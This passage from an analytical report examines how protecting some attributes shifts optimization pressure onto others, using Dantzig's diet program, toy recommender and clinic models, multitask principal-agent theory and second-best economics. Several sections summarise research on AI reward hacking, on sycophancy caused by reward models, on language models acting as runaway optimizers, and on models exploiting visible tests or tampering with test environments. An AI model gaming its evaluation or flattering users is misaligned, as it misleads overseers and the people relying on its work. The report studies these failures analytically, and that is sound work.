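In the early 1950s, when Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. In a 1990 essay quoted by Conversable Economist, he described a program with more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Its objective was to make him feel as full as possible, and it scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water.

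The first solution was plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so the program treated all its weight as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it.

The next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements did not limit salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped bouillon cubes at three a day, which he remembered as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

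The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. After he added that cap, the menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which apparently had similar nutrients, in place of the bran. Anne then took over and put him on her own diet, which borrowed some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

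Textbook versions of the story differ. *Optimized Diet*, for example, has several litres of vinegar instead of 500 gallons, and says the story's truth is "not entirely out of the question". Dantzig was recalling events from nearly forty years earlier, so the exact quantities may be unreliable.

The failures in this story had different causes, though it is sometimes taken to show that omitted values always cause trouble. The vinegar came mostly from a data error. The bouillon came from a missing limit on salt, which the doctor had thought too obvious to write down. The move from bran to molasses resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, since a close substitute replaced bran as soon as the cap applied. The caps don't seem to have made the diet worse, since two pounds of molasses a day, though still a bad idea, is much better than 500 gallons of vinegar.

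Capping one food at a time is slow when there are 500 foods. Locks tried capping everything at once, using 392 foods on sale in Stillwater, Oklahoma, in 1976. The first program's only cap was 90 servings of each food a month, or one at every meal. The cheapest diet had 20 foods and cost $15.55 a month, with both white and brown sugar at every meal. Locks then tightened the caps by setting a minimum number of meals between servings of each food, and added 12 rules about taste. The new diet had 68 foods and cost $34.51 a month, and two nutritional consultants thought it relatively good.

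Even so, 56 of the 68 foods were at their caps. Locks's added minimums also tended to become exact quantities. A rule requiring at least 60 servings of meat, poultry or fish produced exactly 60, and one requiring at least 30 servings of fresh fruit or juice produced 22 of juice and 8 of bananas. The variety came from the rules, and the program supplied no more of it than they demanded. (Both programs also required whole servings, so the counting rule does not strictly apply to them.)

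### When costs or benefits are curved

When Dantzig presented his work to economists in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "the world is nonlinear". According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that one could use the model only where an application satisfied its axioms.

The objection matters here because diminishing returns can keep an attribute away from its floor. Suppose the recommender system from the previous section has a proxy objective of twice revenue plus quality. If the sum of the four attributes cannot exceed 20, the agent puts all 20 into revenue. If instead the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, each additional unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the last, and the agent chooses 8.94 for revenue and 4.47 for quality. A solution like this is called *interior* in revenue and quality because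 both lie strictly between their bounds. Diversity and well-being, which have no weight in the proxy, are at 0 in both cases.

Curvature also changes how much weight an attribute needs to rise above its floor. Suppose that x + y ≤ 4, both floors are 0, and the agent maximizes x + wy, where w is the weight on y. For any w below 1, y stays at 0. If the score is instead (1 − e⁻ˣ) + w(1 − e⁻ʸ), each extra unit of x adds less, and y leaves its floor once w exceeds about 0.018. A weight of 0.1 raises y to 0.85. Adding a small, roughly estimated weight for a neglected attribute might therefore help a lot where returns diminish and not at all where they are constant. Increasing returns push an agent further towards extremes.

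The counting rule does not apply to curved problems, although a related rule limits how many constraints can matter in a convex one. Theorem 1 holds for curved costs too, so curvature does not protect an attribute with zero weight if lowering it frees something the agent can use.

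## What one added protection does to the attributes still unprotected

By Theorem 1, if an agent never stops optimizing, adding a protection cannot lower the final level of the attributes still unprotected. The result can differ for agents that stop early or that care a little about what their objective omits. The worked cases below are this report's own arithmetic, and each concerns a different kind of agent.

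### An agent that never stops

In the recommender system, an agent that maximizes revenue plus quality ends with both at 7.07 and with diversity and well-being at 0, for a true utility of 14.14. If a rule requires diversity to be at least 5, diversity uses 5², or 25, of the 100 units of attention, and the agent splits the other 75 between revenue and quality. Revenue and quality each fall to 6.12, true utility rises to 17.25, and well-being stays at 0.

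The attention given to diversity came from revenue and quality, which each fell by 0.95. This is displacement, but the agent had pushed both of those attributes too high. A strict enough rule would still do harm. True utility peaks at 17.32, when the rule sets diversity at 5.77, and falls below 14.14 when the rule requires more than 9.43.

Protecting diversity increases the pressure on the attributes still unprotected, as people who worry about partial protection often say it will. *Optimization pressure* here means the amount by which the agent's score would rise if one more unit of the shared resource became free. If R units of attention are available for revenue and quality, the agent's best score is √(2R) and the pressure is 1/√(2R). The diversity rule reduces R from 100 to 75, so the pressure rises from 0.071 to 0.082. The added pressure does not reduce well-being, which is already as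 low as it can go.

Extra pressure matters more when a penalty keeps an attribute up, as the airline fine does. Suppose a second rule fines the agent half a point for each unit by which well-being falls short of 3. If diversity is at 0, a small cut in well-being from 3 gains the agent 0.44 points per unit, which is less than the fine, so it leaves well-being at 3. If a rule requires diversity to be at 5, the same cut gains 0.52 points per unit, so the agent accepts the fine and lowers well-being to 2.89. The diversity rule has made the fine too small to keep well-being at 3, although true utility still rises from 16.49 to 19.43.

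### An agent with a target

Suppose instead that the system only has to bring revenue plus quality up to 12, and then stops. It starts from the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. The way to reach 12 with the least attention is to raise revenue and quality to 6 each, which takes 72 units of attention instead of 50. The system therefore has to take the extra 22 units from diversity and well-being.

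If the optimizer takes 11 units each from diversity and well-being, both fall to 3.74 and true utility is 19.48. If a rule keeps diversity at 5, the optimizer takes all 22 units from well-being, which falls to 1.73, and true utility is 18.73. The rule leaves diversity 1.26 higher and well-being 2.01 lower, which is a net loss because the principal values the two equally.

The rule affects the maximizer and the agent with a target differently because it reduces only the maximizer's total take. Starting from (5, 5, 5, 5), the maximizer takes all 50 units of attention that diversity and well-being use, and the rule cuts this to 25. The agent with a target takes 22 units with or without the rule, so it takes from well-being whatever the rule stops it from taking from diversity.

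The result also depends on what the agent would have done without the rule. If it would have taken all 22 units of attention from diversity, the rule only changes which attribute it drains. Diversity stays at 5, well-being falls to 1.73 instead, and true utility is 18.73 in both cases. A weaker rule that sets a floor of 3.74 for diversity would work better here, because the agent would have to take 11 of the 22 units from well-being, which raises true utility to 19.48. If the agent would have drained only well-being, a rule about diversity has no effect.

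A maximizer passes through these states on its way to the corner. Suppose it starts from (5, 5, 5, 5) and moves one unit of attention a day into revenue and quality, drawing evenly on diversity and well-being where it can. Without the rule, this takes 50 days. With the rule, the agent exhausts well-being in 25 days and then has nothing left to take. The system with the rule is worse for most of the 50 days and becomes better only from about day 44. An evaluator who compared the two after a month would find 17.25 with the rule and 18.97 without it, and might well recommend repealing the rule, even though the principal would be better off with it three weeks later.

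Some researchers want to build agents that do stop. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for an agent whose goal is to bring the expected totals of several quantities into an acceptable range. One of its examples is buying ten apples or oranges for at most a euro each. Many plans satisfy a goal like this, so the agent can use separate safety criteria to choose among them. In the recommender system, such a criterion might favour taking 11 units from each attribute, the plan that the diversity rule excludes.

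An existing system may not stop at the target it is given. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports that language models sometimes behave like runaway optimizers on tests modelled on biology and economics, where too much of a quantity can be as bad as too little.

### An agent that takes whatever is cheapest to take

So far the agent has been indifferent about where its resources come from. Real agents usually find some things easier to cut than others, and their order of preference need not match the principal's.

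The manager of a hypothetical clinic has to find 10 staff hours a week to meet a target for waiting times. The manager can take them from the staff newsletter, follow-up calls to patients or training, each of which now gets 10 hours a week. Each hour cut causes the manager 1 unit of trouble if it comes from the newsletter, 2 if it comes from the calls and 3 if it comes from training. The clinic's owners, who are the principal, value an hour at 1 in the newsletter, 5 in the calls and 2 in training. The manager cuts whatever causes the least trouble, and the owners protect each activity only after it has been cut.

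| Protected | Source of the 10 hours | Loss to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Newsletter | 10 |
| Newsletter | Follow-up calls | 50 |
| Newsletter and calls | Training | 20 |
| All three | None available | 0, but the manager misses the target |

Protecting the newsletter makes the loss five times as large. Protecting the calls as well undoes most of the damage, but the clinic is still worse off than with no protections. If the newsletter were worth 5 an hour and the calls 1, the first protection would instead have cut the loss from 50 to 10. The number of protections is therefore a poor guide to how well the principal is doing.

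The order in which the owners add protections also matters. Protecting the calls first would change nothing immediately, since the manager wasn't cutting them. But if the owners later protected the newsletter, the manager would cut training instead of the calls, and the loss would rise to 20 rather than 50.

The table leaves out the value of shorter waits, which makes its last row look better than it is. If meeting the target is worth 30 to the principal, the net results from top to bottom are 20, −20, 10 and 0. With only the newsletter protected, the clinic would do better to abandon the target.

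### Comparing sensitivities

A single comparison explains these results. Suppose that a protection keeps a small amount ε of the shared resource in attribute p, which the agent would otherwise have taken. The agent replaces a fraction d of it by draining another unmentioned attribute, n. It goes without the rest, so some attribute j in its proxy objective receives less. If nothing goes to waste, true utility changes by approximately

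ε × [σₚ − dσₙ − (1 − d)σⱼ],

where σ is the sensitivity of each attribute.

When the agent replaces everything it loses, d is 1 and the formula reduces to σₚ − σₙ. The protection helps if the protected attribute is more sensitive than the one the agent drains next, and does harm if it is less so. At the clinic, protecting the newsletter saves hours worth 1 and loses hours worth 5. Protecting the calls then saves hours worth 5 and loses hours worth 2.

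For the maximizer, well-being is already at its floor, so d is 0 and we only need to compare diversity and revenue. With diversity at 5, the sensitivity is 0.100 for diversity and 0.082 for revenue, so a slightly stricter rule would still help.

A large protection changes the sensitivities as it takes effect, so the formula has to be applied in small steps. When the agent with a target has drained diversity and well-being to 3.74 each, both have a sensitivity of 0.134, and the first small transfer between them changes almost nothing. By the time the rule has restored diversity to 5, diversity's sensitivity has dropped to 0.100 and well-being's has climbed to 0.289. This is also why the weaker floor was better when the agent would have drained diversity alone, since that floor stops at the point where the two sensitivities are equal.

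Conservation provides a rough estimate of d. *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025) discusses US government restrictions on logging old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest. The restrictions cut annual harvests there by about 2.1 billion board-feet and encouraged an increase of 1.7 billion elsewhere in North America. If the harvest is the quantity that moves, d is about 0.8. To know whether the restrictions helped wildlife overall, one would still have to compare the value of the forests spared with the value of those logged instead.

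Balmford and colleagues make that comparison for two hypothetical projects that each return 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature. If the land grows soy in Brazil, production moves mainly to countries with less biodiversity, such as Argentina and the United States, and the local gain probably exceeds the loss elsewhere. If the land is arable land in the UK, the country imports more wheat, barley and oilseed rape, mostly from places with more biodiversity. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, the damage in the British case could be up to about five times the local benefit. Both calculations are deliberately simple and assume that other land replaces all the lost production, so d is 1 in each case and the outcomes differ because of what the replacement farmland displaces.

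Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use sensitivity to decide which attributes a proxy objective should include. Their Theorem 3 assumes an *efficient* agent, which never lowers an unmentioned attribute more than its gains require. Suppose the proxy covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state and values them as the principal does. Then any sufficiently small change that raises the proxy score also raises true utility, because it moves resources to attributes where they matter more.

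To follow this advice, the principal has to know its own values and what each attribute costs. To choose a single protection, it also has to know which attribute the agent will cut next. At the clinic, that depends on how much trouble each cut causes the manager, which the owners may not be able to see.

### An agent that partly shares the principal's values

Many agents give some weight to things that nobody measures. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may still care whether the children are happy. Wang and Huang (2026) model such agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They base their model of AI systems on an economic theory of workers who have several tasks.

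In their model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions. The agent divides a budget B of effort among them, and effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The principal values the result at Σwᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where wᵢ is the true weight of dimension i. An evaluation system measures only the first K dimensions and rewards each with a weight rᵢ. The agent then behaves as if it were maximizing Σw̃ᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where

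- w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension, and
- w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

The *alignment gap* λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's own values, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. An agent with a gap of 0 would want exactly what the principal wants, while one with a gap of 1 would give unmeasured dimensions no weight and so be the maximizer from the start of this section.

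Proposition 1 compares the agent's choice with the allocation of effort that would be best for the principal. If the evaluation misses at least one dimension and λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

- each unmeasured dimension gets no more effort than it would in the best allocation, and strictly less if both allocations give every dimension some effort;
- the agent's allocation differs from the best one; and
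- the principal therefore gets less total value than it could have.

The proof uses the ratio w̃ᵢ/wᵢ, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. The agent spreads its effort until the last unit is worth the same to it in every dimension. If the dimensions with the lowest ratio received more effort than in the best allocation, all the others would have to receive more too, which would exceed the budget.

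Pressure can shift onto the unprotected attributes without bad intentions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, lists under-investment in unmeasured quality separately from behaviour such as exploiting visible tests or tampering with the test environment. It warns against combining them into a single rate.

Suppose a coding assistant has 100 units of effort to divide among correctness, speed, readability and security. All four have a true weight of 1, quality is the square root of effort, and the alignment gap is 0.5. Each measured dimension has a reward weight of 1 unless the table says otherwise. The assistant's effort on dimension i is then proportional to the square of w̃ᵢ.

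| Measured | Correctness | Speed | Readability | Security | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Correctness | 57.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 18.90 |
| Correctness and speed | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 18.97 |
| Those two and readability | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 7.7 | 19.41 |
| The same, with readability at triple weight | 16 | 16 | 64 | 4 | 18 |
| All four | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |

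Starting to measure readability cuts the effort on security from 10 units to 7.7. This displacement is possible because security, unlike the maximizer's well-being, still had something to lose. Total value still rises, from 18.97 to 19.41. Readability gains 20.8 units of effort, of which 18.5 come from correctness and speed, where the agent was doing too much, and only 2.3 come from security.

When readability has triple weight, the optimizer shifts effort to it from every other dimension until the last unit spent on readability is worth half as much to the principal as a unit spent on correctness and a quarter as much as one spent on security. The total drops to 18, lower than before anyone measured readability.

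Measuring readability adds it to the proxy objective, whereas a protection, as the term has been used so far, sets a minimum. Suppose the evaluation still covers only correctness and speed, but a rule requires at least 25 units of effort on readability. Security then gets 8.3 and the total is 19.43. In this example, the minimum gives slightly better results than measurement for both security and the total, mainly because the agent has no reason to exceed it.

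The loss to security would shrink towards zero as the alignment gap approached 0 or 1. An agent with a gap near 1 would already be giving security almost nothing, and one with a gap near 0 would hardly respond to the new measurement. This displacement is therefore mostly a problem with partly aligned agents.

Proposition 1 compares the agent with an ideal, not with the same agent under a different evaluation, so it does not show that measuring more dimensions raises total value. Wang and Huang nevertheless cite it for the claim that distortion always grows as coverage shrinks, and they use that claim in a later result about agents with many tools. The table contains a counterexample, in which total value falls from 20 to 18.90 when the principal begins to measure correctness. The top row assumes that an agent nobody evaluates still spends its whole budget of effort, which may be optimistic.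 But total value can also fall when some measurement is already in place. With an alignment gap of 0.3, adding speed to an evaluation that covers only correctness lowers the total from 19.72 to 19.70.

Wang and Huang call the ratio w̃ᵢ/wᵢ the *distortion index*, Dᵢ, and propose calculating it before deployment to predict which dimensions an agent will neglect. This is more practical for AI systems than for human workers because developers can often calculate how a reward model, the program that scores outputs during training, responds to each dimension. Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy. If human raters have trouble telling unwelcome truths from pleasant errors, the reward model gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy.

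The index ranks dimensions correctly when they are equally valuable and respond to effort in the same way. Because an agent has a fixed budget, whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang instead use a fixed cut-off, stating that a measured dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. This fails in the coding example. If correctness and speed are the only measured dimensions and each has a reward weight of 0.9, both have an index of 0.95, yet each receives 39.2 units of effort when the best amount is 25. The correct cut-off here is the root mean square of all four indices, 0.76.

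Anyone applying the index should also check which version they have, because a dimension that the evaluation barely measures scores low in Wang and Huang's version but high in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026). This software library for inspecting reward models bases its "distortion index" on Wang and Huang's framework but defines it as a lack of coverage.

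## Complements, substitutes and the economics of partial fixes

The value of one attribute often depends on the levels of the others, though it did not in the clinic and recommender system examples. The cost of providing an attribute can also depend on the others. Two attributes are *complements in value* if more of one makes the other worth more to the principal, and *complements in production* if more of one makes the other cheaper to provide. Substitutes are the reverse in each case.

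Partial protection is riskiest for pairs of attributes that are complements in value but substitutes in effort. Reading and reasoning, for example, make each other more useful to a child, but a teacher who spends an hour on one has an hour less for the other.

### Value that depends on the combination

In the earlier recommender system example, suppose the agent maximizes revenue plus quality. It ignores true utility, so it ends in the same states however the principal values them. The table shows how those states score when true utility is the sum, the product or the minimum of the four attributes.

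| Rule | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Diversity at least 5 | 6.12 | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 17.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 625 | 5 |

The diversity rule alone achieves more than half of the possible gain when the score is a sum, but with a product or minimum, it achieves nothing until a rule also covers well-being.

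The product gives this result only because well-being is exactly zero. If every floor were 1, the product would rise from 49 with no rule to 185 with the diversity rule and 625 with both rules. The minimum would still be 1 after the diversity rule, so a principal who values outcomes by their minimum gains only by protecting whichever attribute is currently worst.

### Protections that carry another attribute along

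Complements in production can make a protection do more than its authors intended. Suppose that a factory maximizes output, *x*, and that nobody has told it to care about the upkeep of its machines, *m*, or the safety of its workers, *s*. All floors are 0, and the factory has 10 units of resources, so that

x + m²/2 + s²/2 − ms/2 ≤ 10.

The last term is a saving, perhaps because accidents damage machines. With no rules, the factory sets upkeep and safety to 0 and output to 10. If a rule requires upkeep of at least 4, the factory also raises safety to 2, because this cuts the combined cost of upkeep and safety from 8 to 6 and leaves more for output.

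Theorem 1 does not apply to this factory because it assumes that raising an attribute always costs something. If the last term were + ms/2, upkeep and safety would be substitutes in production, and the upkeep rule would leave safety at 0. If a fine were keeping safety above 0 in that case, the rule would weaken the fine's effect, as the diversity rule did in the previous section.

### Paying for one task out of several

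Wang and Huang built their model on the economic theory in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In that theory, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The principal receives a benefit B(t) but sees only imperfect measures of the effort. It pays a fixed wage plus a rate αᵢ for each unit of measured performance on task i. The agent dislikes risk, so the principal has to pay more overall if the agent's pay varies with luck.

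One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). Tests measure basic skills with an error variance of σ², and nothing measures thinking. If the teacher would put some effort into both, the best rate of pay for test results is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of a little more effort on each task, and r is the teacher's aversion to risk. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. The cross-cost term, C₁₂, measures how much more burdensome extra effort on one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other. It is positive if the tasks are substitutes in production and negative if they are complements.

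When test pay leads the teacher to put one more unit of effort into basic skills, effort on thinking falls by C₁₂/C₂₂. The numerator is therefore the value gained minus the value displaced, the same comparison as in the previous section, with C₁₂/C₂₂ as *d*. Here *d* can be negative, and then paying for basic skills also increases the teaching of thinking. Noisy tests or a cautious teacher make the denominator larger, which lowers the rate.

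Suppose the tests are perfect (σ² = 0) and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1. The best rate is 1 if the tasks do not interact, 0.5 if C₁₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 if C₁₂ is −0.5. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the best rate is −0.5, which means the teacher is fined for good results. But a teacher could avoid the fine by letting scores drop, which takes no effort. The best workable rate may then be zero, even though the school values basic skills and can measure them perfectly.

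Complementarity in value enters the formula only through B₁ and B₂, which depend on how much of each task the school already gets.

### Missing incentives

Few home remodelling contracts reward a builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and a completion date is easy to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this with a case in which speed and care are complements in value but perfect substitutes in production. The builder divides time between speed, which the owner can measure, and care, which the owner cannot. A job done without care is worth nothing, however fast it is. The builder will willingly work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage.

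With a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care, and will follow the owner's wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, draws all of the builder's time away from care and makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. This result depends on the builder's goodwill, since a builder who disliked careful work would neglect it even without a bonus.

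Commercial building contracts often do reward timely completion. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the work being more standardized, which lets buyers specify and check quality. They also acknowledge a rival explanation, that homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline would soon lapse.

Holmström (2016) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that a principal can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by paying for it directly or by paying less for whatever competes with it. The principal can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first worker don't draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. This is impossible when the tasks are inseparable, as with the speed and care of one person's work.

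Small errors in designing such pay can have large effects. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, find that the best contracts in their model are generally fragile, so a slight change in circumstances can make the agent's effort collapse.

### Which outside activities to forbid

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask which personal activities an employer should forbid during working hours if it can ban an activity but cannot limit the time spent on it. Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth $50 to the firm, and the employee receives $20 of this as commission. A call home is worth $80 to the employee for the first hour and nothing after that. A side business is worth $80 for the first hour and $25 for each of the next seven.

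The employee will spend one hour on the call, which is worth more than the $50 of work it replaces. The firm should allow it, because people will accept a lower wage for a job with such freedoms. The side business will take all eight hours, since even the last is worth more to the employee than the commission. Those hours are worth $255 to the employee and $400 to the firm, so the firm should ban it. For any given amount of time, the side business is worth at least as much as the call, so the case for a ban depends on how much excess time an activity attracts, not on how little it is worth.

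If the commission rises to $30, the employee will spend only one hour on the side business, and the firm should allow the side business. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict people most where performance is hardest to measure and commissions are therefore low. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly as a sensible response to this problem.

In this model, an employee banned from one personal activity spends all the freed time on the firm's work and none on other personal activities, because the model assumes that the value of each personal activity is independent of the others. If the employee had two similar side businesses, banning one could lead them to spend more time on the other, much as capping bran led Dantzig's program to choose molasses.

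### Keeping the agent unsure which tasks will count

Students who do not know which topics an exam will cover have a reason to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, analyse when a principal gains from this kind of uncertainty. Their agent has two measurable tasks and finds one λ times as burdensome as the other, but the principal does not know which.

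To get an agent to work on both tasks, a principal who states rates of pay openly has to pay λ times as much for the one the agent finds harder. But an agent who finds that task easy would choose the same contract and work only on that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of openly stated linear contracts can induce both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

Suppose instead that the principal commits to a coin toss and the agent has to work before learning the result. One task will earn a rate β and the other kβ, where k is between −1 and 1, and the coin decides which is which. Specializing is now a gamble, while an agent who works equally on both tasks earns the same either way, apart from measurement error. If the agent works on both, the gap between the two efforts is

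ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] ÷ [rβ(1 − k)].

For example, let λ be 1.2, β be 1 and k be 0. An agent with a risk aversion r of 1 puts 0.306 units of effort into the easier task and 0.124 into the harder one. When r is 4, the efforts are 0.231 and 0.186. If both tasks openly earned the same rate, the harder one would get no effort.

The principal has to pay the agent for bearing the extra risk, so the coin toss is worthwhile only if the principal is unsure which task the agent prefers and the agent is sufficiently averse to risk. An agent that maximizes its expected score would treat the coin toss as an average of the two pay schemes and work only on the easier task.

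The tasks must also be strong enough complements in value to the principal. Ederer and colleagues set the principal's benefit at (δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort)/(δ + 1), which equals the average of the two efforts when δ is 1 and approaches the smaller effort as δ grows. The coin toss can beat open contracts only if δ exceeds λ, so that the principal's need for balance outweighs the agent's preference for one task. This secrecy does not protect attributes that the principal cannot measure, because the toss only determines which existing measure is used.

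### The theory of second best

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe their results as variations on the general theory of second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An ideal allocation of resources has to meet many conditions, such as every price equalling the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, meeting the others is in general no longer best, even where that is possible.

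Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, illustrates this with a small country that produces good X and imports goods Y and Z at fixed world prices. Tariffs make people buy too much X and too little Y and Z. Suppose the government cannot change a 100% tariff on Z, welfare is the cube root of the product of the three quantities, and consumers get the tariff revenue back. The results are then as follows.

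| Tariff on Y | Tariff on Z | Welfare (free trade = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 94.5 |
| 33% | 100% | 96.1 |
| 0% | 100% | 95.2 |

A government that abolishes a 33% tariff on Y makes its people worse off. Cheaper Y draws buyers away from X, which helps, but also from Z, which they already buy too little of. Once the tariff falls below 33%, the harm from lost sales of Z exceeds the benefit from lost sales of X.

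In this literature, two goods are substitutes if a higher price for one increases demand for the other, once buyers have been compensated for the increase. All three goods here are substitutes by this test, although the product makes them complements in value as defined above. Lipsey explains that when Y is a substitute for both X and Z, its best tariff lies between zero and the tariff on Z. If Y is a complement of X, its best tariff is higher than the one on Z. If Y is a complement of Z, as coffee machines are of coffee, the government should subsidize Y.

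### Piecemeal reforms that do help

Economists later found some partial reforms that raise welfare under known conditions. One is to shrink every distortion by the same proportion. *Comment on The Welfare Loss from Price Distortion* credits this result to *Price Distortion and Economic Welfare* (1970) by Foster and Sonnenschein, who warned that the analysis needs stringent conditions.

Raimondos-Møller and Woodland (2006), in *Steepest Ascent Tariff Reforms*, give a formula that explains why it works. In a small trading economy with one household, a small change dt in the list of tariffs t changes welfare by

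t′S dt ÷ H.

S is a matrix that records how net imports respond to prices, with welfare held constant. H is positive if, roughly, people buy more when they become richer. If every tariff in the vector t falls by the same small fraction ε, then dt = −εt and the change in welfare is −ε t′St/H. Standard consumer and producer theory implies that t′St is never positive, so welfare cannot fall if H is positive. This holds regardless of which goods are complements or substitutes.

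Another reform cuts only the highest tariff. Hatta (1977), in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure*, proves that lowering it to the level of the second highest raises welfare in a small country if three conditions hold:

- people do not buy less of any good as they become richer;
- the good with the highest tariff is a substitute for every other good, in both consumption and production; and
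- the same is true of goods that the country does not trade.

If the government in the example could change both tariffs, starting from 33% on Y and 100% on Z, halving both would raise welfare from 96.1 to 98.6. Cutting only the tariff on Z, to match the 33% on Y, would raise it to 99.1. Levelling also worked best in the previous section for the agent whose target would have drained only diversity.

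Lipsey doubts that such rules can guide actual policy. They usually cover one kind of distortion, such as tariffs, but a real economy also has monopolies, pollution and poorly informed buyers. Many also assume that goods are substitutes and leave out effects on innovation. He recommends judging each reform in its own setting and using theory as a reminder to look for side effects elsewhere.

He also rejects the rule that two small distortions are better than one large one, but his numerical example is wrong. He says that when the three goods have equal weight in welfare, a 50% tariff on both imports is worse than a 100% tariff on one. By his own formula, welfare is 98.1 with the equal tariffs and 95.2 with the single tariff. If the single tariff is always twice the equal rate, the ranking reverses only when the equal tariffs exceed about 800%, so the rule holds in this example at any ordinary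 rate.

### Regulating one of two pollutants

Power stations that burn less coal to reduce carbon dioxide also emit less sulphur dioxide. But switching to biofuels for the same purpose can increase water pollution from farms. Stranlund and Son (2015), in *Prices versus Quantities versus Hybrids in the Presence of Co-pollutants*, study how to regulate one pollutant when the regulation of another may be poor. Leaving out uncertainty, a firm that emits q₁ and q₂ has an abatement cost of

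c₀ − c₁(q₁ + q₂) + (c₂/2)(q₁² + q₂²) − wq₁q₂.

The pollutants are complements in abatement if *w* is positive, meaning that cutting one makes it cheaper to cut the other, and substitutes if *w* is negative. Let c₁ be 10, c₂ be 2 and the tax on the second pollutant be 3. Introducing a tax of 3 on the first pollutant reduces its emissions by 2 units whether *w* is 1 or −1, but emissions of the second pollutant fall by 1 unit if *w* is 1 and rise by 1 unit if *w* is −1.

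The sign of *w* therefore affects how strict the regulator should be. If each unit of emissions does a constant amount of damage, D₁ or D₂, and the tax on the second pollutant is stuck at p₂, the best tax on the first is

p₁ = D₁ + (w/c₂)(D₂ − p₂).

Suppose D₁ is 4, D₂ is 7 and p₂ is 3, so the second pollutant is undertaxed. The best tax on the first is 6 if the pollutants are complements and 2 if they are substitutes. A tax equal to the damage, 4, would be best only if *w* were zero or the tax on the second pollutant were correct. If the second pollutant were overtaxed, the best tax on the first would be below 4 for complements and above 4 for substitutes.

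A binding cap on total emissions of the second pollutant removes the need for any adjustment. Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Multiple Pollutants, Uncovered Sectors, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies*, show this with the example of a carbon tax on coal-fired power plants. The carbon tax can affect welfare by changing sulphur dioxide emissions if those emissions are taxed, but not if a binding permit scheme fixes their total. The cap prevents harmful displacement onto sulphur dioxide, but it also prevents the benefit when the pollutants are complements, because other firms can use any permits that a cleaner plant no longer needs.

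Uncertainty about abatement costs also affects whether a tax or permits work better for the first pollutant. A tax lets emissions vary with costs, while a fixed number of permits does not. Stranlund and Son find that if the second pollutant is taxed and each extra unit of it does more damage than the last, complementarity strengthens the case for permits on the first, and substitutability strengthens the case for a tax. Ambec and Coria's *Prices vs quantities with multiple pollutants* finds that when one regulator sets both policies, taxing one pollutant and capping the other is sometimes best for complements, but never for substitutes.

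## When a finite list of protected attributes is enough

A list of protections that covers every attribute works even if nobody knows how much each attribute is worth. If each attribute has a floor at its present level, any state the agent can reach has at least as much of every attribute as the present one. That state cannot be worse under any utility function that rises with every attribute, even if the proxy objective is badly wrong.

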